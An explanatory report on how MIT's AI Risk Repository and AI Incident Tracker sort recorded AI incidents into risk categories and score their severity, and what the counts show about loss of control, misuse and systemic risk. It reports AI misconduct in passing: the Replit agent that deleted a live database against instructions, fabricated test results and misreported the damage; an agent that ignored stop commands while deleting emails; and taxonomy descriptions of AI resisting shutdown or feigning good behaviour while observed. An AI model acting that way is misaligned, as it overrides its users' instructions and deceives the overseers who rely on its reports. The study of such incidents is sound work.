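# How the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts recorded AI incidents into risk categories, and what the counts show about catastrophic risk

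## How the risk categories were built

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of the risks that published papers and reports attribute to artificial intelligence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it and sort its entries both by what causes a risk and by what the risk consists of. The same categories have since been used to sort recorded AI incidents, which makes it possible to count how many involve the kinds of risk that could become catastrophic.

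The catastrophic risks considered here are loss of control, catastrophic misuse and systemic risk. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the goals of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily correct the behavior. Catastrophic misuse means people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Systemic risk means harm across a society or an economy, such as concentrated power or failed governance. EU law uses this last term more broadly.

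Each incident count draws on three projects. The Repository lists possible risks, which need not have happened. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 of them, taken from 74 frameworks. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which records events, mostly ones that journalists have reported. The AI Incident Tracker, another MIT project, uses a language model to sort the AIID's events into the Repository's categories. In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page reported 1,600 classified incidents.

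### Risk, harm and incident

Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, based on the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of risk. The definition sets no minimum likelihood or size, so it covers plagiarism as well as pandemics.

Harm is the injury or loss itself. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that divides harm into tangible and intangible kinds. The scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tangible harm requires observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms, so it is hard to know whether it occurred.

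The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. "Alleged" means that the harm doesn't have to be proven. "Near harm" covers cases such as Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, where only luck or circumstance prevented injury. Harms that have not yet occurred or been detected are classed separately, as "issues".

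Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act tie incidents to harm that has actually occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also counts cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raise catastrophic risk. The AIID's definition has no such clause, so a loss-of-control event that alarms a company's engineers but injures no one qualifies only if it isLogged as a near harm.

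Anyone can submit a report to the AIID. Most reports are news stories, and some are legal allegations or other public disclosures. Editors review them and group those about the same event into one incident record. In March 2026, the database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The Repository's preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), puts the number of "real-world instances" of harm or near harm in the AIID at more than 3,000. That is almost certainly a count of reports, not incidents. Paeth and colleagues, some of whom edit the database, counted about 750 incidents behind more than 3,000 reports in 2024.

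The editors also have to decide where one incident stops and the next begins. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, is a single record. A long-running disinformation campaign may get one record for the whole campaign and another for a particular fake video that attracted its own coverage. Harm spread thinly over a population, which makes up most of systemic risk, is even harder to divide into incidents. The AIID indexes such cases, including a YouTube recommendation system that reportedly pushed election-fraud content towards the users most inclined to believe it, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare.

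### From published papers to a list of risks

Slattery and colleagues set out to fix the inconsistent use of terms across AI risk frameworks. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. The team first collected the frameworks to find out what they had in common.

In April 2024, the repository's researchers searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. These searches, citation-chasing and a first round of expert suggestions produced 17,288 distinct articles. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them using ASReview, software that uses each screening decision to move articles likely to be relevant up the queue. They stopped when relevant articles no longer appeared, leaving 9,343 unscreened. The software had placed one of four papers the researchers considered essential several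 thousand places down the queue, and they found it only after switching to a different model, which placed it in the first two records. The researchers read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

The Repository drew only on documents that proposed a classification of AI risks across sectors and countries, so it left out papers on a single danger, however thorough. It therefore reflects the views of people who write broad classifications, and it covers specialist research on a topic such as biological weapons only to the extent that those people used it.

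By December 2025, authors whose frameworks were already included, other specialists and website visitors had suggested 122 more documents. Of these, 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

Five members of the team then copied the risks from each document into a spreadsheet, recording each risk's name, description and page number and keeping the original wording where possible. A category and its subcategory are separate entries, and a risk that twenty frameworks mention can appear twenty times or more, so the 1,725 entries include a good deal of repetition.

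The first release, in August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 frameworks. The preprint's 2025 revision has 1,612 from 65, and the journal version of March 2026 has the current 1,725 from 74. This growth comes from reading more papers and carries no information about whether AI has become more dangerous. (The increments are also less reliable than the totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new categories for the last step, while the two published totals differ by 113.)

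### Why there are two taxonomies

Some of the frameworks cover how a danger comes about, with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others list particular hazards and harms, such as misuse or noisy training data. The same cause can apply to many different hazards, so the team could not sort both into a single scheme. They built a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy to use together.

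Slattery and colleagues built both taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, coders start with the published taxonomy that looks most suitable and try to sort the material with it. They note what doesn't fit, revise the categories, and repeat until every relevant item has a place. This is faster than building a taxonomy from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy influences the final categories.

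For causes they began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI. It crosses timing (before or after deployment) with cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, from within the system itself) to give eight pathways. The coders found "cause" unworkable, because intent and timing kept getting mixed up in it. They replaced it with "actor", and then, when a reviewer objected that the word confused AI agents with AI tools, with "entity". The finished taxonomy has three variables:

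- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the team took to mean use by end users and not just by developers.

Each variable also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Intent refers to the entity that causes the risk, so an AI system can be coded as acting intentionally. In the preprint's data, coders classified 49% of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals as caused intentionally by AI. They also followed each paper's wording. If a paper described biased text as something "the model generates", they recorded AI as the entity, even where its writers may have meant to blame the developers.

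One reviewer suggested recording severity and probability as well. The team left this for future work, and neither taxonomy separates a nuisance from a disaster. (The Tracker adds a severity score of its own.)

The team started the domain categories from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It sorts twenty risks into six areas and marks ten as "observed" and ten as "anticipated". When the team tried it on 100 entries, many did not fit, especially those about failures of AI systems themselves. The team added a seventh domain for these failures, and new subdomains for competitive races and failed governance. After a second trial on another 100 entries, they reworded several labels to apply beyond language models. One author then coded the remaining 577 entries.

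The revised taxonomy has seven domains: (1) discrimination and toxic content, (2) privacy and security, (3) misinformation, (4) misuse by malicious actors, (5) how people interact with computers, (6) harm to society, the economy and the environment, and (7) the failures and limits of AI systems. The revision dropped Weidinger's distinction between observed and anticipated risks, so the taxonomy doesn't mark which categories cover everyday occurrences and which cover things that may never have happened.

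The current paper divides the seven domains into 24 subdomains, but the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists only 23. The page omits subdomain 7.6, multi-agent risks, which covers harm that arises when AI systems interact and fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. The taxonomy built from the first 777 entries did not include this subdomain. The preprint's 2025 revision does, with a description based largely on a paper by Hammond and colleagues that was found through the expert consultation. Under the database's list, an incident in which two trading systems collude would have to go in a different subdomain.

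The domains overlap, but the coders put each risk in the one subdomain that fit it best. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries; the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. Only one person coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks the same way.

### The subdomains that matter for catastrophic risk

Ten subdomains carry most of the weight in the later counts. The table paraphrases their short definitions.

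| Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Large disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, automated censorship and propaganda, aimed at politics, opinion or behaviour |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Making cyber weapons, including cheaper malware; developing or improving other weapons, from autonomous to biological and nuclear; using weapons for mass harm |
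| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Gaining a personal advantage over others through cheating, impersonation, blackmail or humiliating fake images |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People delegating key decisions to AI, or AI decisions that reduce human control, leaving people disempowered or less capable |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources gathering around those who own or can use powerful AI |
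| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing one another, which makes the release of unsafe systems more likely |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Regulation and oversight that fall behind AI development |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Behaviour by an AI system that goes against ethical standards or human goals, above all those of its designers or users |
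| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI systems gaining abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as deception, cyber-offence or self-proliferation |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI systems failing to work reliably, especially where errors have serious consequences |

Subdomain 7.1 is the closest match to loss of control, but the match is loose. Its short definition requires only behaviour that conflicts with ethical standards or with what people want, so an abusive chatbot might qualify. Slattery and colleagues give a longer description in the preprint, which begins with AI that rivals or surpasses human intelligence and then covers systems that resist shutdown, accumulate resources and feign good behaviour while observed. Sorting incidents by the short definition will probably put far more of them in 7.1 than sorting by the longer description.

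Subdomain 7.2 covers dangerous abilities that a system has, whether or not anyone has used them. It exists because an earlier version of 7.1 mixed what systems do with what they are able to do. A model that could help someone design a pathogen falls under 7.2 even if nobody has asked it to. If a terrorist then uses the model, the risk falls under domain 4, which covers misuse, and if the system uses such abilities for its own ends, the risk falls under 7.1.

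The preprint lists four causes of failure under 7.3: a missing skill, conditions that training did not cover, unusual or hostile inputs, and design errors. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign fits easily in this category. But the description also covers systems whose moral reasoning diverges from human values, which is close to 7.1. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself, a coder could defend 7.1, 7.3, or 1.2, exposure to toxic content, whose definition includes harmful advice.

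The closest category to catastrophic misuse is 4.2, which covers both an amateur's malware and a nuclear weapon. An early draft gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subdomain among the system failures, but the team later moved them to 4.2, reasoning that humans usually decide to use them. The rest of domain 4 is mostly about other things, and its subdomains also overlap. For example, the preprint discusses personalised phishing under 4.1, though most people would look for it under fraud. Subdomain 5.2 covers people who hand over decisions to AI for convenience and organisations that do so to keep up with competitors, which is slower and more voluntary than the loss of control its name suggests.

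All of these definitions came from risks described in papers, and news coverage of actual events played almost no part. Two of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 are based on incidents, one on 499 and the other on 135, but the 24 subdomains were already in place and did not change. Sidhu and colleagues list the resulting mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past events among the field's unsolved problems. A paper about risk can specify who acted, what they intended and what followed, whereas a news story often reports only what followed. Some categories, especially 6.4 and 6.5, also describe conditions that build up over years, which seldom enter an incident database as an event with a date and a victim.

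## How a record gets a category and a severity score

A language model sorts each AIID record into these categories. The tool that runs it began as a fellowship project at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Simon Mylius presented the tool as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). Mylius argued for automating the work because the number of reports could soon grow beyond what people can read, and because a tool can re-sort the whole database whenever a taxonomy changes.

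### Two model calls

In the version Mylius described in April 2025, the tool called Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, twice per incident. In the first call, the model received the raw reports, summarised the incident and listed the reported harms. It then assigned a domain, a subdomain and the three causal labels (entity, intent and timing). In the second call, the model scored the severity of each harm.

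The second call received only the structured list of harms, not the news reports. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong scores. However, the second call can't score a harm that the first call missed. The separation also protects only the severity scores, because the model still assigns the risk category using the full coverage, including headlines.

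The tool stores a short justification for every decision and gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information. A June 2025 update, *Incident Tracker* (2025), added fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations so users can find the doubtful cases.

Besides the Repository's categories, the tool assigns each incident one of four risk levels from the EU's AI Act: unacceptable (which the Act prohibits), high, limited or minimal. The June 2025 update also introduced a national-security rating, which covers five areas of impact, including critical infrastructure and information warfare, and labels each threat for imminence, novelty and autonomy.

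### The severity scale

The Repository's domains classify kinds of risk and have no category for deaths or lost money. Mylius therefore added ten types of harm, based on the framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Five cover material damage: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss and the environment. The others are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) left severity to a future version of that framework, so the severity levels are Mylius's own addition.

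The scale originally ran from 0 to 10. In June 2025 Mylius replaced it with one from 1 to 5, tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions, and reclassified every incident.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published thresholds for a five-level scale that it credits to the Center and to Mylius. The group wrote them for a survey of 272 AI experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026). The Tracker's wording may differ in places. The table gives shortened thresholds for four of the ten harm types.

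| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No impact, or minor violations | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
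| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent | Privacy disappears worldwide, or a state watches everyone |

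Level 4 is very wide. For physical harm, it runs from about a hundred deaths to a million. The financial thresholds also leave a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

The levels also mean different things for different types of harm. A leak of two million people's data and an accident that kills 200 people would both score 4. Mylius says that the levels are not equivalent across types, but the Tracker's dashboards let users filter incidents by their highest score in any type, which puts the leak and the accident in the same group. Readers can't learn much about catastrophic risk from a count of "severe" incidents made this way unless it is broken down by type of harm.

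Each type of harm also gets three scores. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a copy of the Tracker's data from 10 June 2026, in which each of 1,498 incidents had 30 severity scores. The direct score covers harm that the incident itself caused, and the indirect score covers secondary harm. The inferred score is for further harm that the model deduces from the information about the incident. Giudici and colleagues computed an index of how far the scores lean towards the top of the scale. It was higher for inferred than for direct scores in nine of the ten types, and equal in the tenth. Anyone who takes the highest of the three scores will therefore tend to get a more alarming picture than the direct scores give. (The data also contain some zeros, although the published scale starts at 1. Giudici and colleagues treated them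 as no recorded harm.)

A score of 1 ("negligible") is also ambiguous because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran into related problems when they used an MIT-based severity scale to decide which of ten cases deserved an international response. Psychological harm from chatbots and a wave of non-consensual deepfakes each scored 3 in several types of harm but did not reach 4 in any of them, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. A security hole in a platform for AI agents scored 2 or 3 for the harm that had occurred, but would have scored 4 or 5 for the harm an attacker could have caused.

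By late 2026 the Tracker had added three types of harm: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. This deals with part of the first problem, but the Tracker still has no way to combine scores across types.

### Two records worked through

Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. Its title refers to "crashes", but its description covers only the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. Faulty sensor data caused an automated system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The AIID lists the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, which killed 157, only as an unreviewed "variant", so the two crashes count as one incident. A variant is a later case with the same causes, harms and system.

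The model classified the record under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, with AI as the entity and the outcome as unintentional. That seems right, although the pilots were fighting an automated system they could not correct, which is close to a literal "loss of control". The crash differs from the scenarios in subdomain 7.1 because it was caused by a bad sensor reading and a system that relied on it.

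The record of the Lion Air crash has a direct physical harm score of 4. Including the second crash would raise the deaths to 346, but the score would still be 4 on MIT FutureTech's thresholds. A 5 would require either a threat to humanity's existence or more than a million deaths, which is over 5,000 times the Lion Air toll. No accident involving a single aircraft could come close to that many deaths, so there could be a long series of terrible accidents without any scoring 5 for physical harm.

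The other example is harder to classify. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also fabricated test results and data, and wrongly told the user that the deletion could not be reversed.

The incident could reasonably go under 7.1, because the agent acted against its user's stated goals and the definition of 7.1 includes deception among the means misaligned systems may use. It could also reasonably go under 7.3, because an agent that loses track of an instruction and then generates false statements about its work is unreliable, whether or not it was pursuing a goal. Choosing between them requires knowing why the agent acted as it did, which press reports rarely establish.

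The model chose 7.3, again with AI as the entity and the outcome as unintentional, even though two of the five headlines in the record used the word "rogue". I.e., the press framing did not settle the label in this case. Because the tool allows only one subdomain, the record adds nothing to a count of 7.1. Someone looking for early signs of loss of control would miss it by searching that subdomain alone, and would have to read through 7.3 as well. (The AIID displays machine labels for 988 records, far fewer than the Tracker covers, so the Tracker may have relabelled this one since.)

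The MIT team has suggested replacing the single label with a relevance score for every category. The Replit record could then score highly on both 7.1 and 7.3.

### How far the labels agree with people's

Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score that differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points. A few differed by much more, and disagreement was more common for types of harm with no numbers to guide the score. He made these checks before the scale changed, when 2 points was a fifth of the range. It is now half the range, so the 20% figure can't be applied to the current scores.

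The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the next check, a pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the raw reports and the same instructions as the model. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains, plus a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. The team compared eight models' labels with the agreed ones, including those from Claude Sonnet 4, which the Tracker was using at the time.

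For severity and EU risk level, where the categories have an order, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the difference between the two scores, so a 2 and a 3 count as 1, and a 1 and a 4 count as 9. The disagreement expected by chance is what would result if each reviewer gave each score as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

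The two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.31 on severity, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 on EU risk level, called "moderate". The severity figure is less bad than it looks, because most incidents cause no harm of most types and agreeing on that raises kappa very little. Suppose two reviewers make 100 ratings. Both give a 1 in 90 cases and a 3 in two, and in the other eight one gives a 1 and the other a 3. They match 92% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.29. However, they agree on only two of the ten cases in which either of them saw substantial harm, which are the cases that matter for catastrophic risk.

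Several models matched or beat the human figures on severity, domain and causal labels without any change to their instructions. The models that fell short of the human figure on subdomain missed it by about one incident in ten. Four of the eight models had a negative kappa on EU risk level, meaning agreement was worse than chance.

The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, to review the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the EU instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three best models on severity, was 69%.

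These results are encouraging but establish rather little. The team wrote the clarifications after seeing the errors on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans to set aside separate incidents for future checks. The human benchmark is also low. The two people showed only fair agreement on severity, so a model can match that level and still often be wrong. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the human figure measures agreement between two individuals before discussion, while the model's figure measures its agreement with their consensus. A consensus should contain fewer slips than either person's first attempt, so it should be easier to agree with.

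Another incident-monitoring project avoided that last problem by comparing raters in pairs throughout. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.69 between a language model and a human for injuries involving autonomous vehicles, compared with 0.56 between humans. For incidents involving chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. This is some evidence that language models can do such work about as well as people, but the model was deciding whether incidents matched two definitions, which is easier than choosing among 24 subdomains. The study also had only a handful of raters and reports that its comparison has negligible statistical power.

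Giudici and colleagues counted ten incidents in the Tracker's data with a direct financial score of 5. If the Tracker uses MIT FutureTech's thresholds, each of these incidents caused at least $100 billion in direct losses, which is hard to believe. The Tracker's threshold may be lower, or the model may have counted something other than direct losses, such as a fall in a company's share price.

MIT planned to follow the pilot with a larger validation study and a reclassification of the whole database. It has evidently done some of the reclassification, since by late 2026 the Tracker was reporting all incidents on the scale with 13 types of harm, using a pipeline built and run by Arcola AI. The larger study has not appeared. MIT says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. But according to the Tracker's main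 page, *How is AI harming us?*, a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

### When the labels change

Reclassification makes figures from different dates hard to compare. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older dashboard, listed 3% of incidents as unacceptable under the EU's AI Act and 35% as high-risk. Its newer dashboard lists 5% and 26%. New records or new labels could have caused the shift, which would be informative about AI incidents only if it came from new records.

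In the older dashboard, 426 incidents in one domain made up 35% of the total, so it covered roughly 1,200 incidents, of which about 425 were high-risk. The Tracker now has 1,600 incidents, of which 26%, or about 415, are high-risk. The number of high-risk incidents therefore stayed level or fell slightly while the database grew by almost 400. New records alone could explain this only if hardly any of them were high-risk, so relabelling very probably explains most of the drop in the high-risk share.

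The cause of the rise in the unacceptable share is less clear. The rise implies an increase from about 35 incidents to 80, which would make around 11% of the new records unacceptable. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, the share for 2025 was 4%, after rising each year since 2022. Some of the increase may be real, but relabelling probably contributed here too. Comparing the old and new labels for the same 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data would show how much relabelling contributed.

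### Errors in rare categories

Even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading count of a rare category. Suppose 10 of those 1,498 records belong in 7.1, and the model finds all 10 but also wrongly puts 1% of the other 1,488 there. The category then holds about 25 records, 15 of which don't belong, even though the model was right about 7.1 for 99% of all records. If the model also misses three of the 10, the count is 22, more than twice the correct number, and only seven of those records belong there.

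The pilot was far too small to rule this out. A model that classified all ten incidents correctly could still have an error rate of about 25%. To show with reasonable confidence that its error rate is below 1%, a model would have to classify about 300 randomly chosen records without a mistake.

An easier approach for rare categories such as 7.1 is to read every record the model puts there and remove the ones that don't belong. Finding the records it missed takes more work, and cases like Replit's suggest that 7.3 is the first place to look.

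## How many records touch loss of control, misuse or systemic risk

MIT's taxonomy has no category called "catastrophic", so anyone who wants a count must first decide which subdomains to include. Depending on that decision, the share of the same records that touches catastrophic risk can be about 3% or about 40%.

### Two ways to group the subdomains

| Risk | Narrow grouping | Wide grouping |
|---|---|---|
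| Loss of control | 7.1 | 7.1, 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) and 5.2 (loss of human agency) |
| Catastrophic misuse | 4.2 | All of domain 4 |
| Systemic risk | Domain 6 | Domain 6 and 3.2 (pollution of the information ecosystem) |

MIT did not define either grouping, and readers can reasonably choose another. The narrow grouping includes only the closest match for each risk. The wide one adds conditions that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet, or a public that no longer agrees on basic facts.

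The wide grouping also includes a lot of ordinary crime. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which scammers used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to trick a couple in Florida into paying a vet's fee. Under the wide grouping, this would count as misuse, as would an attack on a power grid.

Even the narrow grouping defines systemic risk broadly, because domain 6 includes lost jobs, artists' complaints about copying and the energy use of data centres. A count limited to concentrated power, races between developers and failed governance would use only subdomains 6.1, 6.4 and 6.5. Neither grouping includes 7.3, where the model classified the incident in which a Replit agent deleted a database.

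### Counts by domain

The most recent full breakdown comes from the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues analysed. For its older set of 988 labelled records, the AI Incident Database gives counts only for the five largest domains. The combined figure for domains 5 and 6 is therefore 988 minus the total for those five.

| Domain | Older set | Share | June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
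| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 28.6% | 567 | 37.9% |
| 7 AI system safety and failures | 261 | 26.4% | 314 | 21.0% |
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22.2% | 243 | 16.2% |
| 3 Misinformation | 109 | 11.0% | 196 | 13.1% |
| 2 Privacy and security | 76 | 7.7% | 112 | 7.5% |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 40 (with domain 6) | 4.0% | 42 | 2.8% |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental | see domain 5 | | 24 | 1.6% |
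| Total | 988 | | 1,498 | |

Domain 6 contains 24 records, or 1.6% of the total, which is the narrow count for systemic risk. Loss of control and misuse are harder to count because they depend on subdomains that are small parts of large domains. The domain totals greatly overstate both risks. Well over a third of the recorded incidents fall in the domain that includes dangerous misuse, and another fifth fall in the domain that includes loss of control.

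### Finding the rare subdomains by subtraction

The AI Incident Database also lists the five most common subdomains in the older set: 7.3 with 253 records, 4.3 with 193, 1.1 with 115, 3.1 with 105 and 4.1 with 84. Subtracting these from their domain totals shows how much room is left for the others:

- Domain 7: 261 − 253 = 8 records for 7.1, 7.2, 7.4 and 7.5 together.
- Domain 4: 283 − 193 − 84 = 6 records for 4.2.
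- Domain 3: 109 − 105 = 4 records for 3.2.

The 6 is an estimate of the number of records in subdomain 4.2, because no other subdomain remains in domain 4. The 8 is only an upper limit for subdomain 7.1, which could have no records.

The subtraction assumes that every record has exactly one domain and one subdomain, and that the two agree. The first assumption is fairly safe because the tool allows only one label in each taxonomy, but the second is less certain. Suppose the model gave three records of fake nude images the subdomain 4.3 but the domain 1, because they are also toxic content. Domain 4 would then contain only 190 of the 193 records in 4.3, and the estimate for 4.2 would rise from 6 to 9. A few mismatches can substantially change a remainder this small, and any errors in the labels themselves would add to the uncertainty. The results therefore support an estimate of fewer than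 ten or so records in 4.2, rather than an exact count of six.

MIT's older dashboard provides a rough check on the count for 4.2. The MIT AI Risk Initiative placed 329 of the dashboard's 426 domain 4 records in 4.3, which leaves 97 for 4.1 and 4.2 together, compared with 90 in the set of 988. If 4.1 still had at least the 84 records it had in that set, 4.2 had at most 13 of roughly 1,200 records, or about 1%.

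Most of what the Tracker calls misuse is fraud, impersonation, sexual deepfakes, propaganda and surveillance, which fall under subdomains 4.1 and 4.3. In the older set, misuse (domain 4) made up 29% of records, and the remaining subdomain, 4.2, made up 0.6%. By June 2026, domain 4 had grown to 38% of records. If 4.2 still made up about 2% of the domain, it had about 12 records, or 0.8% of the total.

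The same scaling gives at most about 10 records for subdomain 7.1 in June 2026. Adding the 12 for subdomain 4.2 and the 24 in domain 6 brings the narrow grouping to about 46 records, or 3% of the total. The wide grouping has at least 591 records, counting only domains 4 and 6. Adding the small remainders from domains 3 and 7 and all of domain 5, though the grouping includes only part of it, would raise the count to about 650. The wide grouping therefore makes up between 39% and 43% of all records, and nearly nine in ten of its records come from domain 4.

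Anyone who quotes a figure for "catastrophic" incidents from the Tracker should therefore name the subdomains it counts. It also helps to check how much of the figure remains without subdomain 4.3.

### How the mix has changed

Misuse (domain 4) has grown fastest. Between the older set and June 2026, the total rose by 510 records, and domain 4 rose by 284, or 56% of the increase. This fits the older dashboard, where the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributed 57% of incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. Relabelling may explain some of the difference between the two sets, but probably not most of a change this large.

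The growth is mainly in fraud. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents in 4.3, the fraud category, rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all incidents. On an earlier timeline, the Initiative found very few cyberattacks among the previous three years' malicious-actor incidents. A steep rise on a chart of "malicious use of AI" therefore mostly reflects scams and deepfakes.

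The share of records in 7.3 fell over the same years, but domain 7 as a whole grew from 261 records to 314, more slowly than fraud did. The smaller share therefore doesn't mean that AI systems failed less often.

TIME reported that incidents in human-computer interaction rose in 2025, including cases of what it called "ChatGPT psychosis", while misinformation and discrimination incidents declined. People who become dependent on a chatbot or deluded by one fit 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use. The wide grouping includes only 5.2 from domain 5, so it excludes these cases, though they may seem related to loss of control. In domain 6, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found at most three incidents in any year, which is too few to show a trend.

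In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still ranked malicious actors first and system failures second by number of incidents. The vast majority of the malicious-actor incidents were in subdomain 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation). The newer records include more cases that resemble the narrow categories, though. Atherton, who writes the AI Incident Database's roundups, sorted the 148 records added from May to July 2026 into broad themes. Of those records, 27 covered scams, 25 influence operations, 12 synthetic sexual imagery, and 11 a combined theme of AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

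Two of those 11 look like clear cases of 4.2. In one, an operator reportedly used a language model to run ransomware against a company's live database. In the other, an attacker reportedly used AI to break into a cloud account for extortion. A third is a candidate for 7.1: an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. (It resembles the Replit case closely enough that the model may well have chosen 7.3 again.)

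Other records in the batch could go in 4.2 if "mass harm" is read broadly. One concerns an allegation that ChatGPT helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, and another concerns an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly implicated in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school. Atherton grouped the first with chatbot harms and the second with public-sector power.

Two clear cases in 148 is 1.4%, compared with 0.6% in the older set. This might be the start of a rise, but one case more or fewer would change the percentage a lot. Atherton also warns against treating the themes as measures of frequency. Fourteen of the 25 influence operations concern Kosovo, where Atherton had searched the local press for earlier cases.

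### Severe harm is a different count

The severity scores also suggest that most of the harms were small. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 records, or 78%, scored 1 for direct financial harm, and only the ten doubtful cases mentioned earlier scored 5. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* dashboard, only one incident scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

Harm to infrastructure, the category that most resembles a successful attack on a power grid or water supply, is also almost absent from the records. Its severity index from Giudici and colleagues is 0.251. Direct environmental harm has an index of 0.250, which must be close to the lowest value these data can produce, since almost every record scored 1. Physical harm comes to 0.273, and malicious content is highest at 0.359.

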